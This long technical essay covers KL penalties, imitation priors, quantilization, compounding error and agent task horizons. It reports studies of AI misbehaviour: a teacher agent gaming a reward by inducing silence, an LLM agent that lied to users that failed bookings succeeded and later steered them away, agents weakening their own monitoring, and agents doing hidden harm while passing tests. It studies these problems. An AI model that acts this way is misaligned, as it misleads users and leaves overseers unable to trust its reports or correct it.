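Real networks also differ from the ideal imitator, which nobody could run, and in robotics they can fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate an expert became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations. The KL penalty then pulled the agent strongly toward actions the expert had never shown, which made learning slow and unstable. They fixed this with a prior whose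 uncertainty grows away from the data. The robots learned better, but such a prior also loosens the restraint in situations where no person has shown what to do. Rudner and colleagues wanted the agent to explore there, while Cohen and colleagues worry about what a more capable agent would find.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

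A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a policy that can't exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network determines what fraction of the remaining budget to use.

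With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, each of which the classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. Empty turns take few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these scores before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the KL came from the early turns, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model assigns higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly the whole budget trying to force silence but couldn't do it every time.

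These budgets average 0.08 and 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the averages. The lower averages did not reduce the share of empty turns, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. They conclude that developers should think about total KL rather than KL per token.

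They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one with less optimization.

| Pair compared | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

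A policy within 10 nats of the base model can be certain to do something only if the base model would do it in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them, as the theory predicts. But this is only a guess. Web text includes transcripts with missing lines, so Mixtral may have predicted its training text correctly, and that text may have been a poor record of teaching.

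The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small KL divergence, push an imitator into simple behavior that people don't show. The theorem predicts disasters only if the best way to maximize reward is also usually simple, and the experiment doesn't support that claim. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly, and they describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent hadn't learned to score well.

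### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A limit on KL also restrains an agent less when a few outputs have extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and error, and ask how likely very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t, as it does for wealth or stock market losses. They prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

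An agent can raise its average reward by making rewards above t occur with probability c/t. Each of these rewards is worth at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The table shows the KL divergence needed to add at least 10 points this way for a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e^−t.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
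|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent does best by seeking ever rarer and larger scores, which add almost nothing to the average KL. If those scores are errors, the true value of its work stays about the same as under the base policy while the measured reward goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value is also light-tailed and unbounded.

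Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model followed roughly a bell curve, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one for the larger model scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it in 1% of replies would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, yet the sequence is so improbable that this would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

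So reward models like these probably don't fail through catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed errors can still cause harm if they depend on true value, as they probably do. Even if the errors were heavy-tailed, training would have to find the rare outputs before it could exploit them.

A ceiling on the reward removes the problem. Image guidance already has one, but agents may work toward rewards with no natural ceiling, such as profit. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about the largest gains and losses, which often matter most.

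### How few tokens reinforcement learning changes

Since early 2026, several groups have compared language models token by token before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examines two trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. The version that changed more was trained without a KL penalty, so the distribution stayed nearly the same at most positions even without one.

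The team then had the base model answer problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, and substituted a token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse.

| Text written mainly by | Tokens replaced per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| Trained model | 29 | 5% | 26% | under 8.3% |
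| Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| Trained model without KL penalty | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | under 8.5% |

Many of the tokens that ruined the trained models' answers were plausible words, often interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but each one changed what the model wrote next.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same with a smaller model. Borrowing about 4% of tokens from the trained version recovered 90.5% of its improvement. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers, making them about as long as the trained model's.

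The changes are mostly modest. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the base model typically ranked the trained model's token second and almost always in its top five. Substituting random alternatives there didn't help, so the particular choice of token matters. Most of the differences came where the base model's prediction was uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model did just as well when only the most uncertain fifth of tokens contributed to the training signal.

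*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training works mainly on rare, low-probability tokens and works less well without them. Both findings can hold despite the apparent conflict, because a token can be a model's second choice and still have a low probability.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 38 substituted tokens had a 25% chance under the base model and training made it certain. Each substitution adds 1.4 nats of KL, for a total of 53 nats, or 0.05 per token in an answer of about 1,000 tokens. An agent limited to the same 53 nats could make three separate 1-in-a-million acts certain and have 11 nats left over.

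The studies therefore show that small, scattered changes can transform a result, but not that training tends toward disastrous acts. If anything, they suggest that today's training mostly selects among things the base model was already likely to do. Similarly, Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty. But all this evidence comes from tasks with answers a program can check, and a reward that favored a misleading report might change just as few words.

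### Why one bad patch matters less in a picture

Image generators can also concentrate most of their divergence in one place. A third arm on a person may cover 2% of a picture and leave the rest unchanged, so it would barely affect an average over pixels. Early decisions also shape what comes later in image generation, much as "Alright" does in text, because the generator settles broad structure first.

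Agents differ from image models in two important ways. First, a diffusion model keeps adjusting the whole picture until the last step, so it can sometimes repair an early mistake, whereas an agent can't revise an email it has sent. Second, a bad patch usually damages only the picture. It can do wider harm if someone acts on the picture, as when a fake tumor in a medical scan leads to an operation, but an agent routinely acts on its own output.

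### Limiting the total

The simplest remedy is to follow Cohen and colleagues' advice and limit total KL, as their teacher experiment did. This stops an agent from hiding a large departure in a long episode. The difficulty is choosing the limit. To guarantee that a 1-in-a-million act stays below 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to hold the total under 0.0004 nats. Asking for a malamute costs about 19,000 times as much. A limit that excludes rare disasters would exclude nearly all useful work, and a limit that allows useful work can't exclude the disasters by itself. It leaves the agent free to spend the allowance on whatever the evaluator scores highest, so the evaluator again has to be right about the rare acts. (Quantilization avoids this averaging at a single decision, because its cap applies to each action separately.)

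Developers once monitored total KL more closely than many do now. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target for KL and adjusted β automatically, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. Developers later moved to a small fixed β or no penalty. Lambert's group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert argues that rewards a program can check are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. That may justify dropping the penalty for mathematics, but it is less reassuring when an agent has access to the checking program.

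### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the prior. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only its most credible hypotheses about what a person would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance that a technician reports a gap at 70%, 65% and 60%, and the chance of copying the old reading at 30%, 35% and 40%. The imitator gives reporting 60% and copying 30%. With the remaining 10% probability, it stops and asks a person what to do.

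If the true description of the person is among the credible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an agent with any chance of doing it would exceed every finite KL budget. A hypothesis that adds strange behavior after some future date no longer helps the agent, because the same hypothesis without that addition is also credible and gives the behavior zero probability.

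The idea comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, its probability stays within a bound when the imitator takes over. They also proved that requests for help become rarer over time, but this guarantee is rather loose. It would allow an agent to keep asking at about 1% of its steps after a million steps, which could mean a lot of interruptions if the agent works around the clock.

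Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the list of credible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks could miss the same hypothesis. They also expect the restraint to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best an AI could achieve.

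Even a perfect version of the proposal would fully protect only against acts that people never commit. It would restore only the protection that the true human policy gives, and the arithmetic at the start applies to that policy too. If a real person would commit some terrible act once in a million decisions, the agent can still raise that probability to 1% while adding 0.08 nats of KL divergence.

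### Penalizing where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes the penalty instead of the prior. It compares the situations that two policies reach, along with the actions they take there. In one test, a simulated controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the glucose levels themselves detects this drift.

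They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Raising a 1-in-a-million act to 1% then gives a divergence of 100, while asking for a malamute gives 999. The malamute's divergence is now only ten times the rare act's, down from 84 times under KL.

Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

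true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, any rise in the proxy of more than 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has improved. At a divergence of 100, the proxy would have to rise by more than 6 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

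The new penalty did better in their simulations, where they knew the true reward. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
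| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The ordinary penalty on actions prevented the worst results in every task, but it hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic task and didn't improve on it at all in insulin dosing. The results make every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers report each one at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The new penalty did seem to work over a wider range of strengths.

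Kwa and colleagues note that heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty on situations as well as one on actions, which is another reason to prefer chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the situations add nothing to the actions, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. For these agents, the developer has to decide what counts as a situation and train another network to estimate how unusual the agent's situations are. In a simulation of a patient, the program can read the glucose level directly, but an agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account can change many things that no list of such measurements includes.

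## How consequences accumulate over long sequences of actions

Some of the changes an agent makes to files, accounts and other people's inboxes are permanent. An image sampler, by contrast, keeps revising one unfinished image that nobody uses until the last step. If an agent pays the wrong supplier at its tenth step, the supplier has the money by the eleventh, and the agent can only ask for it back.

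Some agents work more like image samplers. A coding agent can edit a private copy of a program, run the tests, and revise anything before it hands the finished change to a person for approval. A diffusion planner also revises a whole plan before it acts, but it has to take the first action before it can see how the world responds.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to train a model to copy an expert. Developers record the situations the expert meets and the actions they take, then train the model to predict the action from the situation. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of careful driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If the model drifts slightly, it reaches positions that are rare in its training data, predicts less well there, and drifts further, which researchers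 call compounding error.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate in a more general form. Let H be the horizon, meaning the number of steps in the task, and suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance per step that the imitator would choose a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert reaches. Then, ignoring constants,

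expert's total reward − imitator's total reward ≤ ε · H²

One factor of H comes from the H steps at which the imitator could make its first mistake. The other comes from how much a mistake can lose, which is the reward from every remaining step if the mistake leads to a state the training data didn't cover and the imitator never returns to states the data did cover. Ross and Bagnell showed that losses can grow this fast even in an environment with only three states.

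For ε = 0.1%, the table compares an imitator that loses one step's reward for each mistake with one that earns nothing after its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Average loss if it recovers at once | Average loss if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Between 100 steps and 1,000, the loss grows tenfold for the imitator that recovers and about 75-fold for the one that doesn't.

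DAgger can reduce the problem by letting the imitator act during training and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. The limit on its loss grows with μ · H instead of H², where H is the horizon and μ, the recoverability parameter, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. μ is small if the expert can always recover quickly, but if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, μ can be as large as H, and the limit again grows with H² despite the expert's advice.

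### When length matters less, and when it matters more

Foster and colleagues show that behavior cloning often works much better on long tasks than the older bound suggests. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 1% of trajectories. The chance that the policy matches the expert throughout 1,000 recorded trajectories is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, whether each trajectory has ten steps or ten thousand. Comparing the policy with the recordings will therefore almost certainly reveal a mismatch.

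The same reasoning applies to many candidate policies at once. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, there is at least a 99% chance that every policy consistent with the recordings departs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of trajectories. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, the largest total available. If the task is scored only as pass or fail, R and the limit on the average loss stay the same as the task gets longer. If every step earns a reward, R equals the horizon H, and the limit grows in proportion to H.

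This result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and does not become much more complex as the task gets longer. The imitator should also use the same network at every step, because learning a separate rule for each step brings back the quadratic growth. Language models use one network throughout and are trained with the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analyze. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results for text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

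People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. The technicians, for example, copied a reading only some of the time. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary like this and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon. It grows more slowly if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. The result also concerns pure imitation. An agent that follows a reward departs from the recorded trajectories on purpose, so a guarantee that accidental departures are rare covers only part of the problem.

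Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grows by 10% a step becomes nearly 14,000 times larger in 100 steps. The theorem holds even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves, as long as the expert and the imitator both respond smoothly and without randomness.

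The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations alone. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing caused larger errors than imitation at first and smaller ones later.

For discrete choices such as tokens, the error grows at most polynomially, so this result bears more on robots than on agents that write text. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error fell when an imitator committed to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking, or used a diffusion model to choose its actions. More varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies them together with chunking.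 But if the system is already unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in general. A diffusion model can therefore make an agent's steps more reliable, but it can't supply information about the world that the recordings lack.

### Limiting a plan or limiting each choice

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a prior's options. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), to limit how far an agent goes in pursuit of a flawed score. Her example is an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

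If the agent applies q = 0.1 once, to a plan for a whole day of trading, the cap of 1/q covers the entire day, so a crash can become at most 10 times as likely as it was under the prior.

Now suppose the agent makes ten trading decisions during the day and quantilizes each one separately. A crash requires ten particular trades in a row, and the prior would make each of them a tenth of the time. Under the prior, the whole sequence happens once in 10 billion days. But if the evaluator ranks the dangerous trade highest every time, the top tenth contains nothing else, and the agent makes all ten trades with certainty. The bound has gone from 10 to 10 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10 billion. (A crash that depended on just one of the trades could still become at most 10 times as likely, if the other nine didn't affect the opportunity for it.)

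An agent could keep the overall bound at 10 by being less selective at each decision.

| Number of decisions | Bound with q = 0.1 each time | Share of options to keep each time for an overall bound of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 79% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 99.8% |

With a thousand decisions, the agent would discard only the worst 0.2% of its options each time, so it could do little better than the prior. Quantilizing the whole plan allows more useful selection under the same bound, but the agent must then compare complete plans before it acts, which requires predicting how other traders will respond.

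Image generators avoid this difficulty. A program that generates ten complete pictures and keeps the best one can't make any picture more than ten times as probable as it would be in a single draw, and the nine rejected pictures have no effect on anyone. An agent can't try the same day of trading ten times and keep the best attempt unless it has a good simulation.

### Plans that count on luck

An image sampler generates the whole picture, so it can draw a sunny sky if that would raise the score. But an agent chooses only its own actions, and if it plans as though it could also choose the weather, it will leave its umbrella at home even when rain is likely.

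Suppose an agent manages a company's spare cash and has two options. A deposit gains 1 for certain. A bet gains 10 with a probability of 10% and loses 5 otherwise, for an average of −3.5. The prior gives each option 50%, and β is 1. Tilting whole trajectories, as a sampler would tilt whole pictures, multiplies the probability of every outcome by exp(r). The resulting probability of each action a is

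π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · E[exp(r)]

For the deposit, the multiplier is exp(1), or about 2.7. For the bet, it is 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(−5), or about 2,203, almost all of it from the unlikely win. The bet therefore appears in 99.9% of trajectories sampled from the tilted distribution and wins in nearly all of them, although in the real world it would still lose nine times out of ten.

An agent that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty, and treats the odds as fixed, arrives at a different formula:

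π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(E[r])

The multipliers are now 2.7 for the deposit and exp(−3.5), or 0.03, for the bet, and the agent bets about 1% of the time.

| Option | Average gain | Prior | Tilting actions and outcomes together | Tilting actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Bet | −3.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 1.1% |

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the mathematics behind this difference. A form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact inference when each action has only one possible result. When results vary, it is equivalent to variational inference, which finds the best approximation within a restricted family, in this case one where the agent can change only its own behavior.

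Ordinary KL-penalized training handles the gamble correctly if the agent tries it often enough to experience the losses. Methods that learn from a record and then condition on success can get it wrong. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examined models that predict which action people or programs took when things turned out well. In their example, one action always earns 1, while one of two gambles earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The record contains all three actions equally often. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took that gamble. An agent that copies those proportions averages −0.17, although the safe action would earn it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions in the record are already correct.

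Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the world's probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on "earned 1" changes them because it selects the occasions when the gamble paid off. Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the agent did, so that the groups carry no information about luck, and labels each group with its average reward. They compared it with conditioning on reward and with CQL, an established method that estimates the value of actions. The best possible score on each task is 1.

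| Task | Conditioning on reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Most standard tests had hidden the problem because simulated walking and Atari games are almost deterministic, so a lucky sequence of actions works again when repeated. Diffuser's success at simulated walking is therefore weak evidence about guided planning in a less predictable world. Like an image sampler, Diffuser generates future states along with actions, so strong guidance could favor plans that depend on good luck. Replanning after each action helps the agent respond when an outcome is worse than planned, but the agent doesn't recover money it has already lost.

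The same problem arises when we condition an agent on good conduct. If the label means "the job went well", it also covers jobs where the technician copied an old reading and the pump happened to work. Judging the decision by what the technician knew at the time avoids this, but it makes labeling more work.

### How long agents keep going in practice

A coding agent that makes an error often sees a failed test, reads the message and fixes the code. If agents couldn't repair their mistakes, they would rarely complete long tasks. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues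 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If a 27-hour task took 5,000 actions and no mistake could be repaired, a model would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 7,200 actions to succeed half the time. It seems more likely that models make many more mistakes than that and repair most of them.

A 50% success rate is too low for much useful work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted an earlier set of METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. The model measures a task's length by how long it would take a human, and assumes that an agent still working on the task is equally likely to fail in each minute of it. The agent's time horizon is then like a half-life. If it completes a one-day task half the time, it completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. Ord took the fit as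 a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on longer tasks. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, a smaller drop than a constant failure rate would predict.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A more flexible curve had fitted every model's results better if the failure rate fell as the task went on. If T is the 50% time horizon, the curve gives a task of length t a success rate of

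2^(−(t/T)^k)

A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The table applies both versions to a 27-hour time horizon only as an illustration, because the estimates came from older models and tasks.

| Success rate required | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
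| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A falling failure rate raises the chance of completing very long tasks. For a 270-hour task, the chance rises from 0.1% at k = 1 to about 6% at k = 0.6. But a falling failure rate also shortens the tasks that agents can complete with high reliability. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this model and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so it is unclear how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

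The failure rate may fall only because the hard tasks fail early. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. Among tasks still running, the failure rate drops from 27.5% in the first hour to 5.1% in the tenth, even though no single task becomes safer. By then, almost all the hard tasks have failed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual success curves can't distinguish this effect from real improvement within a task, or even rule out that the failure rate within a task rises.

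Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that many failures occur because the model can't do the task, and fewer because of slips that could happen in any attempt. Such an agent needs more ability, and extra care at each step wouldn't help it much.

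Zhao also tested whether longer tasks make individual steps harder. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that a model's error rate on a short task can be lower than its error rate on the same steps within a longer task.

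The time horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of progress hardly changed. That would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Multiplying the human time by ten doesn't multiply the difficulty, or the number of risky steps, by a fixed amount.

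Results from real workplaces are more mixed than those from test tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research work inside the company. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These figures don't contradict METR's, because the tasks and standards differ, but they show that an agent with a long time horizon can still be unreliable at some shorter jobs.

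### Failing a task and doing lasting harm

A success rate counts harmless and disastrous failures the same way. An agent that reports that it couldn't fix a program counts as a failure, and so does one that deletes the program and its backups. An agent can also pass while doing harm, if it deletes somebody else's files to make room for its own and the test checks only the finished program.

Repair keeps reversible errors from accumulating, but it can't do the same for irreversible ones. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps, and at each later step it has a 50% chance of fixing an outstanding error. At any given time, the chance that its work contains an unrepaired error is about 2%, however long the task lasts. Now suppose that one error in a thousand can't be undone. The chance of permanent damage is about 1% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 100,000. Better repair would reduce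 the 2% but not the chance of permanent damage after a given number of steps. It might even increase the total harm, if developers see how well the agent recovers and give it longer tasks.

Permanent damage also makes Foster and colleagues' result less reassuring. Their limit on the average loss is the chance of departing from the expert multiplied by R, the most a trajectory can lose. A 0.2% chance is excellent if the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, but far too high if the worst outcome is the loss of every customer's medical records, even though that chance doesn't grow with the length of the task.

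We can learn little about this kind of loss from METR's tests. Ord lists several ways the original tasks differed from ordinary work: they could all be scored automatically, they involved no interaction with other agents, and they had loose limits on resources. An agent that can rerun a test after a mistake gets credit for persistence, but persistence could do harm in a job where each attempt sends another email or payment.

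Developers can make an agent's work more like a sampler's by delaying its effects. An agent can draft emails that go out an hour later, change a copy of a database, or collect its payments in a list for someone to approve. Then a mistake in the middle of the task can be fixed before it takes effect, like an error in an unfinished image. This works well for software, which may be one reason agents have become useful there first. It works less well for an agent that negotiates a contract or adjusts a patient's medication, because the agent needs to see the response before it can decide what to do next. If a negotiating agent reveals the highest price its company will pay, it can't take that back, and the other side will know the price when making every later offer.

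## How actions change the people and measures that judge them

The classifier that guides an image sampler stays the same throughout denoising because nothing in the picture can alter it, but an agent's evaluators can change while the agent works. For example, the people who will judge a contract the agent negotiates read its messages, form opinions of it, and give ratings that may end up in next year's training data. So an agent can raise its score by doing better work, but also by changing what its evaluators see, what they want, or the data developers use to build later priors and evaluators.

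### False fronts

In the 2022 discussion, the critic who thought that a prior sacrifices quality for typicality imagined replacing the learned evaluator with an army of perfect human labelers. The critic argued that training a network to bring about situations these labelers call good would still end badly by default, because people can easily mistake a bad situation for a good one. The critic compared such a situation to a Potemkin village, named after the painted house fronts that, according to legend, a Russian minister used to impress Catherine the Great. If people give an AI a very hard task, they have to make fooling them at least as hard as doing the task.

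The tilted distribution makes this condition more precise. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points for a finished job and can't tell a real result from a fake. The base policy would do the job properly once in a million attempts and fake it once in 10,000. Equal scores leave that ratio unchanged, so at β = 0.5 the agent fakes the job about 99% of the time. If the evaluator catches a share d of the fakes and gives those nothing, the number of fakes for each real result becomes

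100 · exp(−20d)

Real results outnumber fakes once the evaluator catches more than 23% of the fakes. That threshold rises as the work gets harder. If the base policy would do the job only once in a billion attempts, the evaluator has to catch more than 58%.

Cannell asked why an AI would build false fronts at all, and suspected that the critic was assuming an AI that already wanted to deceive its developers. He again proposed sealed simulations and an evaluator that developers keep retraining. He was also more hopeful than the critic about human labelers and about simpler goals that a program could score, such as how much power people have to shape their own lives.

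An agent can learn to give a false impression without setting out to deceive anyone, if the ratings reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with existing safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent mentioned it. The agent learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had failed, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

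The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting.

The experiment gives each side some support. It was run entirely in simulation and exposed the problem before any real traveler missed a flight, as Cannell would hope. But the researchers could see the tool's error and knew what to look for, and using a stricter evaluator moved some of the dishonesty where it was harder to spot. Deployed agents have also weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in October 2026.

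### Preferences that an agent can change

Even an evaluator who sees everything may come to want something different. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models each person as having a family of reward functions, one for every state of mind the person could reach. An AI's action changes the world and can also change which reward function the person has next. If no way of acting is best by all of these reward functions, someone has to decide which one to judge the AI by.

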